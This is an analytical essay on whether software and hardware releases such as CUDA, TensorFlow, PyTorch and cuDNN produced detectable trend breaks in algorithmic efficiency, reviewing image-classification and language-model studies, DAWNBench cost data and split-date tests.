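# Did major machine learning tools speed up algorithmic progress? The search for trend breaks

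## What would count as a trend break, and which tools might have caused one

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is a fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Matching the accuracy of a 2012 image classifier now takes far less computation than it did then, because methods have improved. Over the same years, software frameworks replaced code that researchers used to write by hand, libraries made standard operations run faster, and chip makers built circuits for neural networks. Did any of these tools speed up algorithmic progress, and could we detect it in the existing measurements?

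Tool makers have documented large speed-ups of particular programs, but a lasting change in the pace of the whole field is much harder to establish because the data are thin. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown warned that their study of image classification, OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, had only a few data points on a few tasks. For language models, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI collects estimates with error bars that run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold improvement a year. With that much uncertainty, only a very large change of pace would be visible, so the lack of a visible break after a tool's release is weak evidence that the tool made no difference.

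### Measuring progress in computation

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. Suppose that in January 2020 the best method needs 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach 75% accuracy on some test, and that in January 2022 a better method needs 2 × 10¹⁸. The requirement has fallen fourfold, which is two halvings in 24 months. The doubling time is therefore 12 months: the time in which algorithmic progress halves the compute needed or, what comes to the same thing, doubles what a given budget achieves. If the requirement falls from C₁ to C₂ over a period Δt, then

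doubling time = Δt / log₂(C₁/C₂).

In the example, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, because someone using the old method would need four times the compute to match it. (Epoch AI calls this the "compute efficiency gain".) Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by that gain. A laboratory that spends 10¹⁹ FLOP with the 2022 method has 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of effective compute by 2020 standards.

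OpenAI found that the algorithmic efficiency of real image classifiers doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. By 2019, it took 44 times less compute than in 2012 to match AlexNet, the neural network that brought deep learning to prominence with its results on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For recent language models, the Epoch AI essay's best guess is around tenfold a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. That guess includes gains from better training data, to which a new framework or chip contributes little directly.

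### Level breaks and slope breaks

A trend break is a lasting change in a time series, either in its level or in its slope. The difference is easiest to see on a logarithmic scale, where equal vertical distances stand for equal ratios and a steady rate of halving draws a straight line. Let C(t) be the compute needed at month t, T the doubling time, and τ the month in which a tool arrives. Let D equal 0 before τ and 1 from τ onwards. Then

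log₂ C(t) = a − t/T − δD − β(t − τ)D.

The constant a sets the starting point. A positive δ is a level break, where the line drops by δ halvings and then runs parallel to its old course. A positive β is a slope break, where the line bends at τ and moves further from its old course every month.

The following table starts from a requirement of 100 units and a doubling time of 16 months. In one case the tool immediately halves the requirement, and in the other it shortens the doubling time to 12 months.

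| Months after release | No break | Level break (one halving) | Slope break (16 to 12 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 16 | 50 | 25 | 40 |
| 32 | 25 | 12.5 | 16 |
| 48 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 96 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

At month 48, a one-off jump and a permanent acceleration give the same number, so an analyst with only one measurement from before the release and one from four years after it could not tell which had happened. Distinguishing them takes several measurements on each side of the release, preferably including some from many years later.

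The choice of scale matters as much as the number of data points. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017), a survey of progress across several tasks, first judged that image recognition was slowing down, but its author then withdrew the claim. Raw accuracy has to flatten as it nears 100%. On a scale of negative log error, the slowdown disappears and the gains from 2010 to 2016 are roughly linear, with a jump, or level break, in 2012 when deep learning arrived.

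That 2012 jump is the clearest break in the early record, but it is a break in performance, which can rise because people use more compute, so it does not show how large any gain in efficiency was. OpenAI's efficiency series starts with AlexNet, and OpenAI did not try to quantify the progress that AlexNet itself represented. Any effect of tools released before 2012 therefore began before the first data point.

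### Ten candidate releases

A tooling release is the public launch of a framework, library, compiler or chip that many researchers then use. Ten such releases could plausibly have caused a trend break.

- CUDA, February 2007. NVIDIA (2006), the maker of graphics chips, unveiled it on 8 November 2006, and the release notes from NVIDIA put the first public beta in February 2007 and version 1.0 in June. CUDA let programmers write general calculations for graphics processors (GPUs) in C.
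- Theano, 2010. Bergstra, Breuleux and colleagues (2010), in *Theano*, presented a Python library that they had been developing since January 2008. It derived gradients automatically and compiled the same formula for an ordinary processor or a GPU.
- Caffe, around the turn of 2013–14. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014), in *Caffe*, looked back in mid-2014 on its first six months in public. It offered ready-made image networks, some of them already trained.
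- cuDNN, 8 September 2014, the date of the announcement by NVIDIA (2014). It supplied tuned GPU routines for the operations that take up most of a network's training time, so that each framework no longer needed its own.
- TensorFlow, 9 November 2015, when Dean and Monga (2015), in *TensorFlow*, announced Google's decision to open the code. Researchers could run one description of a model on a phone or on a large cluster with little change.
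- PyTorch, 19 January 2017, according to the anniversary post that PyTorch published a year later. A researcher could alter the structure of a network while the program ran, which made models easier to debug.
- Tensor cores, 2017. NVIDIA added these circuits to its Volta chips to multiply small matrices quickly at reduced precision.
- JAX, 2018, the year given by Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*. It joined automatic differentiation to a compiler that maps Python code onto different kinds of chip.
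- FlashAttention, 2022. This routine computes attention, the central operation of current language models, with much less traffic to and from a chip's slower memory.
- torch.compile, 2023. This function, part of PyTorch 2.0, turns ordinary PyTorch code into faster compiled code.

Secondary accounts disagree with some of these dates. Dean puts PyTorch in 2016, and so does *AI Frameworks*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning systems. The textbook also says Theano appeared in 2007, but its developers say work on it began in 2008, both in the 2010 paper and in *Theano* (Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues, 2016). With a doubling time of 16 months, a one-year error shifts the supposed break by three quarters of a doubling period, so it is better to use the developers' own dates.

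Even with a correct release date, a tool's effect may not appear as a sharp break, because most of these tools replaced something. Dean reports that Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung had already run a neural network nearly twenty times faster on a GPU in 2004, before CUDA existed. Google had used an internal system, DistBelief, since 2011, and Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues (2015) report in *TensorFlow* that dozens of internal teams had switched to the new system by the time it was released publicly. A release adds only its advantage over the tool people would otherwise have used, and users take years to adopt it. The releases were also close together. TensorFlow came out fourteen months after cuDNN, and PyTorch fourteen months after TensorFlow. Each gap is shorter than one halving time in the image series, so a bend around 2016 would have three candidate causes, and its timing could not distinguish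 between them.

### Two routes from a tool to faster progress

A tool can make the same program run faster. In *cuDNN*, for example, Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) added the cuDNN library to Caffe without changing the core of the framework and improved performance on a standard model by 36%. If all of that counted as algorithmic progress, it would equal about seven months of progress on the 16-month trend. In its *TensorFlow* announcement, Google promised training up to five times faster than with DistBelief, which would equal about three years by the same conversion.

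Headline speedups depend heavily on the comparison. Bergstra and colleagues reported that Theano on a GPU ran up to 44 times faster than the alternatives. That figure compares it with Torch 5, an older library, running on an ordinary processor. On that same processor, Theano was 7.5 times faster than Torch 5. Moving to a GPU supplied the remaining factor of 5.8, with some help from a switch to lower numerical precision. Torch 5 was also easier to beat because it was designed for flexibility rather than speed. Against MATLAB on the same processor, Theano was 1.6 times faster. Chetlur and colleagues reported a range for cuDNN, which ran at 0.8 to 2.25 times the speed of cuda-convnet2, a rival library, depending on how many images the program processed at once.

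Whatever its true size, a speed-up of this kind should produce a one-off gain. Training becomes faster and cheaper once a user switches, and progress then continues at its old rate. This would appear as a level break in a series measured in hours or dollars, but not in FLOP, because doing the same arithmetic faster doesn't change the number of FLOP.

The other way a tool can speed up algorithmic progress is by letting researchers try more ideas in a year, some of which will be better algorithms. Jia and colleagues wrote that reproducing a published result could take a researcher or engineer months. They hoped that researchers who shared the same software would find better network designs sooner. Google expected researchers to exchange ideas faster through working code than through papers alone, and Dean wrote that progress in the whole field accelerates as people build on each other's work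 more easily.

This route would produce a slope break. The number of efficiency doublings in a year roughly equals the number of ideas tried multiplied by the average gain per idea. If a framework lets researchers try a third more ideas and the average gain stays the same, a doubling time of 16 months shortens to 12, which is the slope break in the table above. The faster progress lasts as long as researchers keep working at the higher rate.

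The average may well not hold. Researchers probably try the most promising ideas first, so the additional ones could be worse, and a shortage of chips to test them on could matter more than the hours spent writing code. As a sign of the surge in research, Dean cites a more than 32-fold rise in the number of machine learning preprints per year between 2009 and 2018. If useful algorithms had multiplied at the same rate, a halving that took 16 months at the start of the rise would have taken about two weeks at its end. A 44-fold fall in seven years, which is five and a half halvings, rules out anything close to that, so efficiency has not grown in proportion to research activity. Jia, Google and Dean, who make the case for this route, all built the tools in question. They offer a plausible mechanism and a hope, but no measurement of how fast the field moved before and after.

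In practice the routes overlap. OpenAI points out that efficiency gains let researchers run more experiments for the same time and money, so a program that merely runs faster also speeds up the search for better ones. In *Announcing NVIDIA cuDNN*, Jones promoted the library partly by saying that developers could concentrate on designing models instead of tuning for performance. A convenient framework can also help people produce a faster algorithm. PyTorch's list of research packages from its first year includes a recurrent network from Salesforce that ran 2 to 17 times faster than standard networks already optimised with cuDNN, though it is unknown whether it would have been produced without PyTorch. A single release could thus cause a small step at once and a slight bend later, which is among the hardest patterns to detect in sparse data.

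### Two expectations about what the data should show

Andrej Karpathy, a deep learning researcher, argues in *Nature of progress in deep learning* that progress has for decades been "upper bounded by the computing infrastructure and the software ecosystem". His main example is AlexNet. He says its architecture and training method would have looked extremely familiar to Yann LeCun, who was training image networks in 1989. Karpathy gives most of the credit for AlexNet's advance to the engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, developed GPUs, wrote CUDA, and built the services that supplied and cleaned the ImageNet labels.

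A major release would cause a visible jump in progress only if it suddenly lifted a limit on that progress. Karpathy describes tens of thousands of small advances, with "no single big eureka moment". When he asks what could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years, he cannot name any one thing. CUDA had been public for five years by 2012, and on his account it was one ingredient among many. His view implies that progress would have been much slower without these tools, but it gives little reason to expect a trend break in the year any one of them came out.

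The other expectation is that the trend stays smooth because each tool contributes little. If a field adopts twenty improvements a year, each worth 4%, its efficiency grows by a factor of 2.19. With nineteen, the factor is 2.11, too small a difference to detect in a series of a dozen points. If tools contribute on that scale, and different groups adopt them in different years, no release will stand out. This is compatible with much of what Karpathy says. The disagreement is over how much progress would have slowed without the tools, which a smooth trend cannot settle.

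A smooth line also doesn't prove that the contributions were small. Epoch AI discusses experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older language-model design it replaced. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Such innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute used. When Gundlach's group extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of a gain of more than 20,000-fold. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the total deserves little trust, but the mechanism matters for the study of tools. If a field adopts one scale-dependent innovation and then trains steadily larger models, that single invention will show up as years of gradual algorithmic progress. A chip or library that makes larger runs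 affordable could then raise measured algorithmic progress even if nobody used it to invent anything.

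## Image classification, 2012 to 2022

The longest record of algorithmic progress in deep learning comes from ImageNet, because researchers have tested new classifiers on the same photographs year after year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), the full paper behind OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, retrained well-known models, counted the computation each one needed, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted an equation to other researchers' published results and found a doubling time of nine months. Neither result shows a break after a tooling release, but they could hardly have shown one, since the first rests on six record points and the second is a single average rate.

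### Retraining models to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown asked how cheaply someone could match AlexNet in each later year. Their copy of AlexNet reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy: for 79.1% of the test photographs, the right label was among its five best guesses. They trained later models from scratch until each did at least as well, and ignored any training after that point. The compute for a model is then

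C = 3 × F × N × E,

where F is the number of operations needed to classify one image, N is the number of training images (1.28 million), and E is the number of epochs, or full passes through those images. The 3 is there because a model first classifies each training image and then spends about twice as much computation on learning from its errors. For AlexNet this comes to 3 × (0.77 × 10⁹) × (1.28 × 10⁶) × 90, or 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. EfficientNet, published seven years later, needs 0.39 × 10⁹ operations per image and only four epochs. Its total is 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is 44 times less.

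Hernandez and Brown give figures for 16 models, six of which held the record for lowest compute at some point. The table uses OpenAI's listed publication dates for those six. Its last column shows the doubling time implied by each step from one record to the next.

| Model | Date | Epochs | Operations per image (billions) | Gain over AlexNet | Doubling time since last record (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
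| AlexNet | 1 June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | – |
| GoogLeNet | 17 September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 | 13.1 |
| MobileNet | 17 April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 | 22.9 |
| ShuffleNet | 3 July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 | 2.7 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 30 June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 | 47 |
| EfficientNet | 28 May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 | 13.4 |

A straight line fitted through all six points on a logarithmic scale gives a doubling time of 15.8 months, close to the published 16 months. The doubling time for individual steps varies widely, from under three months to almost four years.

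The models also saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet uses more operations per image than AlexNet, but it needed only eight epochs of training instead of 90. MobileNet saved operations by splitting the standard convolutional layer into two steps. A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image made up of many channels, each of which represents one kind of feature. If a filter covers k × k positions and the layer turns m input channels into n output channels, each position requires k²mn operations. *MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) instead applied one k × k filter to each channel separately and then combined the channels at each position, which takes k²m + mn operations. This reduces the number of operations to 1/n + 1/k² of the original. For 3 × 3 filters and 512 output channels, that fraction is 0.113, a nearly ninefold saving. The whole network needed 569 million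 operations per image, compared with 4,866 million using standard convolutions, and its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

About 95% of the remaining operations were in the combining step. *ShuffleNet* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) cut these by combining channels only within small groups, and then shuffled the channels so that information could pass between groups. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) left much of the design to an automated search, which scored each candidate by multiplying its accuracy by (F/T)^(−0.07), where F is the candidate's number of operations and T is a target number. A candidate with twice the operations therefore needed about 5% higher accuracy, in relative terms, to get the same score. The search directly optimised one of the quantities that Hernandez and Brown later measured.

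Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain to sparser connections, batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers), residual connections (which let signals skip layers), architecture search, and more suitable network sizes. They did not run the controlled experiments needed to measure how much each contributed. Their list includes no frameworks, libraries or chips, as one would expect when the measure counts operations.

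### Splitting the series in 2017

PyTorch came out in January 2017 and MobileNet set a new record three months later, so an analyst looking for an effect of PyTorch might reasonably split the series at MobileNet. The gain over AlexNet rose from 4.3 with GoogLeNet to 11 with MobileNet in 31.0 months, which is log₂(11/4.3) = 1.36 doublings, or one every 22.9 months. It then rose to 44 with EfficientNet in 25.4 months, which is two doublings, or one every 12.7 months. Progress seems to have become almost twice as fast just after PyTorch arrived.

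With the split moved eleven weeks, to ShuffleNet, the gain rose from 4.3 to 21 in the 33.5 months before the split and from 21 to 44 in the 22.8 months after.

| Split at | Doubling time from GoogLeNet to the split (months) | Doubling time from the split to EfficientNet (months) | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, 17 April 2017 | 22.9 | 12.7 | Acceleration |
| ShuffleNet, 3 July 2017 | 14.6 | 21.4 | Slowdown |

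Moving the split from MobileNet to ShuffleNet turns the acceleration into a slowdown of similar size. ShuffleNet needed about half as much compute as MobileNet, an improvement that would take nearly 15 months at the average pace, but it appeared only 77 days later. Whichever period includes that step therefore looks fast. The result still depends on the split if the series starts from AlexNet instead of GoogLeNet. The doubling time then falls from 16.9 months to 12.7 with the split at MobileNet, but rises from 13.9 to 21.4 with the split at ShuffleNet.

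A framework takes years to spread, so a change of slope caused by PyTorch should still appear if the split date moves by eleven weeks. These data cannot show whether progress became faster or slower after early 2017. They also don't show that the pace stayed the same, because the position of two points could hide a moderate change in either direction. A later section works out how large a break six points could reveal. OpenAI's table dates *ShuffleNet V2* a month too early, since Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) presented it in July 2018, but neither split uses that point.

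Nobody set a record in the 31 months between GoogLeNet and MobileNet. TensorFlow and PyTorch both came out during that gap, and cuDNN came out nine days before GoogLeNet's publication date. Any effect these tools had on the pace of progress between late 2014 and early 2017 is therefore spread over a single interval. Accuracy did improve in those years. ResNet-50 reached 92.8% when Hernandez and Brown trained it fully, compared with 88.0% for GoogLeNet. But it needed 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match AlexNet, about twice as much as GoogLeNet. The series doesn't capture the gain in accuracy because it measures only the compute needed to reach 79.1%.

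One plausible cause of the burst of records in 2017, unrelated to frameworks, is that more researchers began looking for models that need few operations per image. Howard and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues were both designing networks for phones and other small devices, so they cared more about operations per image than the designers of the most accurate networks did. Such a shift in focus would make efficiency records fall faster even without better tools.

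PyTorch also doesn't fit the history of the record models very well. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), the GoogLeNet paper, describes training on ordinary processors with Google's DistBelief. Howard and colleagues trained MobileNet in TensorFlow. Tan and Le released EfficientNet's code in a TensorFlow repository for TPUs, Google's own chips. The supposed PyTorch acceleration therefore begins and ends with models built by TensorFlow users at Google. The acceleration is no better evidence for TensorFlow, which had been public for 17 months when MobileNet appeared, because it disappears when the split is moved to ShuffleNet.

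### How measurement choices move the result

Some of the uncertainty comes from how Hernandez and Brown trained the models. The learning rate sets how much a model adjusts after each batch of images. Their original schedule cut it tenfold after 30 epochs, and many models passed AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden drops with a smooth decline for the later models they trained, but kept AlexNet on its original schedule. This often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. They defend the change by saying it made no meaningful difference to final accuracy, which is a fair reason to think it didn't distort the models. It still moved the results by as much as two doublings, or 32 months of progress at the average rate.

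The adjustment may not help every model equally. With the smooth schedule, MobileNet needed 11 epochs to cross the threshold and ShuffleNet needed 24. If both had crossed at epoch 31 under the old schedule, their gains over AlexNet would have been about 4 and 16 instead of 11 and 21. The step between them, which decides the outcome of the split test, would have been fourfold instead of twofold. Hernandez and Brown don't say which models crossed at epoch 31, so this is only an illustration of how much a training recipe can matter.

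AlexNet was trained for longer than necessary. It had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the remaining 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. If training had stopped at epoch 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of 44-fold, and a doubling time of about 17 months over the same seven years. This correction divides every later gain by the same number, so it slows the pace between AlexNet and GoogLeNet from 13 months per doubling to about 17.5 but does not change either result of the split test.

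The last point, EfficientNet, is also sensitive to a difference of a single training epoch. Hernandez and Brown got the figure of four epochs from Tan rather than training the model themselves. In Tan's run, he had shortened the warm-up, an initial phase with a low learning rate, from five epochs to one. If EfficientNet had needed five epochs in total, its gain would have been 35-fold and the doubling time since ShuffleNet would have been about 31 months instead of 21.

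The choice of accuracy threshold can matter even more. Erdil and Besiroglu used their fitted equation to estimate how quickly the compute requirement fell at different levels of top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's top prediction.

| Top-1 accuracy | Estimated halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

The pace varies by more than a factor of ten between the top and bottom rows. Most of this variation comes from the bottom row. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time changes by less than a third. An old model can reach an easy threshold with a moderate increase in compute, so better algorithms appear to save little. Near the limit of what current models can do, an old model might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so the measured saving becomes very large.

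Erdil and Besiroglu found faster progress than Hernandez and Brown, and they cite the low threshold as one reason. Their own table gives this explanation little support, so most of the disagreement must come from something else. They put AlexNet's top-1 accuracy at around 63%, and for thresholds of 60% and 70% their equation implies halving times of under eight months, less than half of the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found.

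Hernandez and Brown were reassured to find a 17-month doubling time at ResNet-50's higher accuracy of 92.9%. That check uses only two models, and the figures for it conflict. OpenAI lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for a larger version of EfficientNet (one teraflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁶ FLOP). This is a 23-fold reduction, but OpenAI lists it as 10-fold. The larger EfficientNet took 71 epochs at 0.70 × 10⁹ operations per image. By the formula above, that comes to 2.2 teraflop/s-days and a gain of about 8, so the listed 0.75 seems to leave out the factor of 3 for training. With OpenAI's dates, the doubling time is 12 months for a 23-fold gain and 18 months for an eightfold gain. The check therefore doesn't show that the pace is the same at both thresholds.

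### Falling dollar costs in DAWNBench

Hernandez and Brown's FLOP counts leave out gains from better use of GPUs, faster GPU routines and lower-precision numbers. Savings in operations can also differ a good deal from savings in running time. Zhang and colleagues calculated that ShuffleNet should run 18 times faster than AlexNet on a phone's processor, but measured a speed-up of about 13. Ma and colleagues discuss a technique that removes 75% of a network's operations but makes it slower on a GPU, which they trace to cuDNN's special tuning for 3 × 3 filters. A library can thus influence which algorithms are worth using, and an idea that saves many operations may find few users because the available library runs it slowly.

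Dollar costs do include these effects. DAWNBench was a competition to train an ImageNet classifier to 93% top-5 accuracy as quickly or as cheaply as possible. Hernandez and Brown report that the cost fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, and date the cheaper result to September 2017. That date is a year too early. Stanford DAWN's official list of entries, *imagenet training*, dates the $2,323 entry to October 2017 and the $12.60 entry to September 2018. Stanford DAWN's *Introducing DAWNBench* (2017) announced the competition's launch on 29 November 2017.

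With the corrected dates, the cost halved about every six weeks for eleven months. It then fell at a rate of one halving every two years, reaching $7.43 in March 2020. The sharp slowdown in late 2018 is much more likely to have happened because the first entries were expensive and the competition quickly removed the waste than because algorithmic progress slowed. The organisers' other entry from October 2017 used different chips and a different framework and cost $1,113, so half of the starting price was already avoidable. Both opening entries used ResNet-152, which needs 11 billion operations per image, while the later record-setters mostly used ResNet-50, which needs 4.1 billion. Both designs already existed, so that saving came from picking a smaller network.

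Four of Google's entries help show what the fall in cost consisted of. For all four, Google trained ResNet-50 on machines listed as the same type, with one Cloud TPU.

| Date | TensorFlow version | Training time | Cost | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | 1.7 | 12 h 27 min | $82.07 | $6.60 |
| April 2018 | 1.8 | 8 h 53 min | $58.53 | $6.59 |
| September 2018 | 1.11 | 5 h 53 min | $27.00 | $4.60 |
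| September 2018 | 1.11 | 2 h 45 min | $12.60 | $4.60 |

Petrik (2018), in *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, attributes the 1.4-fold speed-up from March to April to the new version of TensorFlow. This comparison comes about as close as any in the image data to isolating the effect of a tool. Measured in dollars, the speed-up equals nearly eight months of progress on the 16-month trend, but it does not count as progress when measured in FLOP. Google may have improved its training code in the same month, which would make the framework's share smaller. By September the hourly price had dropped by 30%, for reasons unrelated to algorithms or tools. The two September entries list the same model, machine and framework version, but one took less than half as long as the other. Unlisted details evidently made more difference than the upgrade from TensorFlow 1.7 to 1.8.

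The 1.4-fold gain is unlikely to be luck. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) reports that, across several reruns of the leading entries, training times typically varied by less than 14% around their average. For ResNet-50 on a single TPU, the variation was 4.5%.

Coleman and colleagues also found that even these heavily tuned entries used their hardware poorly, with some running at a tenth of the chip's peak speed. An entry from the teaching and research group fast.ai used the low-precision numbers that tensor cores need, but spent about 85% of its time on routines that didn't use those cores. Even competitors in a speed contest made little use of the new circuits, so ordinary researchers probably took longer to benefit from them. A new chip's effect would then be spread over several years as software was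 adapted to it.

The gains also depended on one another. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) reports experiments that removed one improvement at a time from the best entry for CIFAR10, a set of smaller images. High performance required chips with low-precision circuits, software that supported them, and a training method adapted to large batches of images. Dividing credit among the chip, the framework and the algorithm is somewhat arbitrary when each is of little use without the others.

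DAWNBench can show that one version of a framework beats another, but it started too late to test for trend breaks. Its first entries date from October 2017, after the release of cuDNN, TensorFlow and PyTorch, so it has no results from before these tools to compare with the later pace of progress. The organisers stopped taking entries on 27 March 2020, according to Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* page.

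### One average rate from published results

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to get around the small number of record points by using many more models. They extended an existing dataset of 124 image classifiers, taking at most three from any paper, and recorded each one's accuracy, publication year, training compute and number of training images. Their equation for top-1 accuracy P is

logit(P) = logit(σ(C) × σ(D)) + ε,

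C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute),

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(data).

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, logit is its inverse, and ε is random noise. C is effective compute and D is effective data. Because the equation multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either limits accuracy. The year appears in C because better algorithms let a researcher do more with the same compute, and in D because they may also let a model learn more from the same images.

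The doubling time follows from the coefficients. Doubling the compute adds α_compute × ln 2 to C, and waiting a year adds α_year. Algorithmic progress therefore matches a doubling of compute after

T = ln 2 × α_compute / α_year years.

With the estimates of 0.154 for α_compute and 0.159 for α_year, the doubling time T is 0.67 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the equation to many randomly resampled versions of the dataset. The average doubling time was 8.95 months, the source of the published figure of nine months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. This interval means that algorithms made compute between 1.4 and 10 times as effective each year. As Epoch AI points out, it includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months. It also includes all four doubling times from the split test.

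The equation cannot show a trend break because it has only one α_year for the whole period. If progress had sped up in 2017, the fit would have returned some average of the old and new paces. An extra term such as γ × max(0, year − 2017) would let the slope change, and separate values for each year would allow any pattern. Erdil and Besiroglu considered yearly values but decided against them because they had too few models, most of them from later years. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant, because "our data is simply not sufficiently high quality to answer such questions".

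Even the simpler equation was hard to estimate from the data. Quite different sets of coefficients fitted almost equally well, and in 2% to 5% of the resampled datasets the best fit was one of these alternatives. Erdil and Besiroglu had to add mild assumptions about plausible values to keep the data-scaling estimates realistic. Newer models also tend to use more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the year from that of compute. Adding a coefficient for a change of pace would have made these problems worse.

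The same paper attributes 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a network from 2016, to algorithms, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later and much larger network. This drop is not evidence of a trend break in algorithmic progress. The paper's equation holds the yearly rate of algorithmic progress fixed, so the share fell because compute and data grew faster.

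### How the studies treat tools

Hernandez and Brown trained nearly all their models in PyTorch, mostly with its example code and suggested settings, so a network from 2014 benefited from software written several years later. Using almost the same software throughout makes the comparison of architectures fairer. But it also cancels out most direct benefits of newer tools, so the series could show an effect of PyTorch only if PyTorch helped researchers develop better architectures.

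Unlike Hernandez and Brown, Erdil and Besiroglu excluded reimplementations of earlier models. They considered the reported results unreliable, and they worried that newer compilers and libraries such as cuDNN might make an old model look better than it originally was, which would make later progress look smaller. They suggest that this is another reason why Hernandez and Brown found a slower pace. They also excluded models produced by architecture search, a rule that would remove EfficientNet, the last of the six records.

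The results only partly support the concern that newer software made old designs look better than they were. When Hernandez and Brown trained the models fully, several did worse than their inventors had reported. GoogLeNet reached 88.0% rather than 89.9%, and ResNet-50 reached 92.8% rather than 93.3%. MobileNet did slightly better, with 71.0% top-1 accuracy against 70.6%. Newer software evidently didn't raise the final accuracy of old designs much, though Hernandez and Brown did little tuning, which may have offset some of the benefit. However, they suspect that their AlexNet started from better initial values than the original, which would have helped it learn and made the total gain look smaller than it was.

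Faster libraries should hardly affect Hernandez and Brown's counts of operations, but they could affect Erdil and Besiroglu's results. When Erdil and Besiroglu could not count operations from a model's design, they estimated compute by multiplying training time, the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and utilisation (the share of peak speed the run achieved). When they could not work out the utilisation, they often assumed 30%.

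Suppose a training run performs 3 × 10¹⁷ operations at 30% utilisation, and a new library raises utilisation to 45%. The run now finishes in two thirds of the time. An analyst who still assumes 30% will estimate 2 × 10¹⁷ operations and conclude that the compute needed for the same accuracy has fallen by a factor of 1.5. The analyst would be mistaking the library's speedup for algorithmic progress, worth about five months on the nine-month trend. How much this error contributed to the nine-month figure depends on how many of the models needed their compute estimated this way, and on how far their real utilisation rose over the decade.

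## Language models before and after 2017

The nine-month estimate for image classifiers depended partly on guesses about how well researchers used their chips. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided that problem by calculating compute from the size of each model and its training text. They estimated that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. In the most direct published test for a trend break, they found faster progress after every dividing date they tried, but the gap was large only for the start of 2017, less than three weeks before PyTorch came out. This is weak evidence that tools sped up progress, because the gap mostly disappears when the dividing date moves a year either way.

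### The models and the equation

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss L is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. Papers usually report perplexity, which is e^L. A perplexity of 20 means the model's uncertainty is about the same as if 20 tokens were equally likely to come next.

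Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and from 25 evaluations of their own. Each model had a perplexity on at least one of Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. About 231 models also had the other data the analysis required, which were a publication date, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the size of the training text. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Ho and colleagues used at most three models per paper in the main analysis, so that a group of similar models would not make the results look more certain than they were.

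The equation starts from a known scaling law, in which loss falls as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D grow. Ho and colleagues let both become more effective each year:

L = A × N^(−α_param) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + B × D^(−β_data) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀)).

Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. A and B differ between benchmarks, because some texts are harder to predict than others, but the other coefficients are the same for all three. Progress appears in the two yearly coefficients. If α_year is positive, a model published a year later does as well as an older one with more parameters, and β_year does the same for training text. The time in which each resource doubles in effectiveness is

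T_N = ln 2 × α_param / α_year and T_D = ln 2 × β_data / β_year.

Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the growth rates for N and D add, and the doubling time for compute T_C follows from 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. With the preprint's central estimates (0.068 for α_param, 0.004 for α_year, 0.040 for β_data and 0.036 for β_year), T_N is 11.8 years and T_D is 0.77 years, which makes T_C 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The published median of 8.4 months comes from refitting the equation to 100 resampled versions of the dataset.

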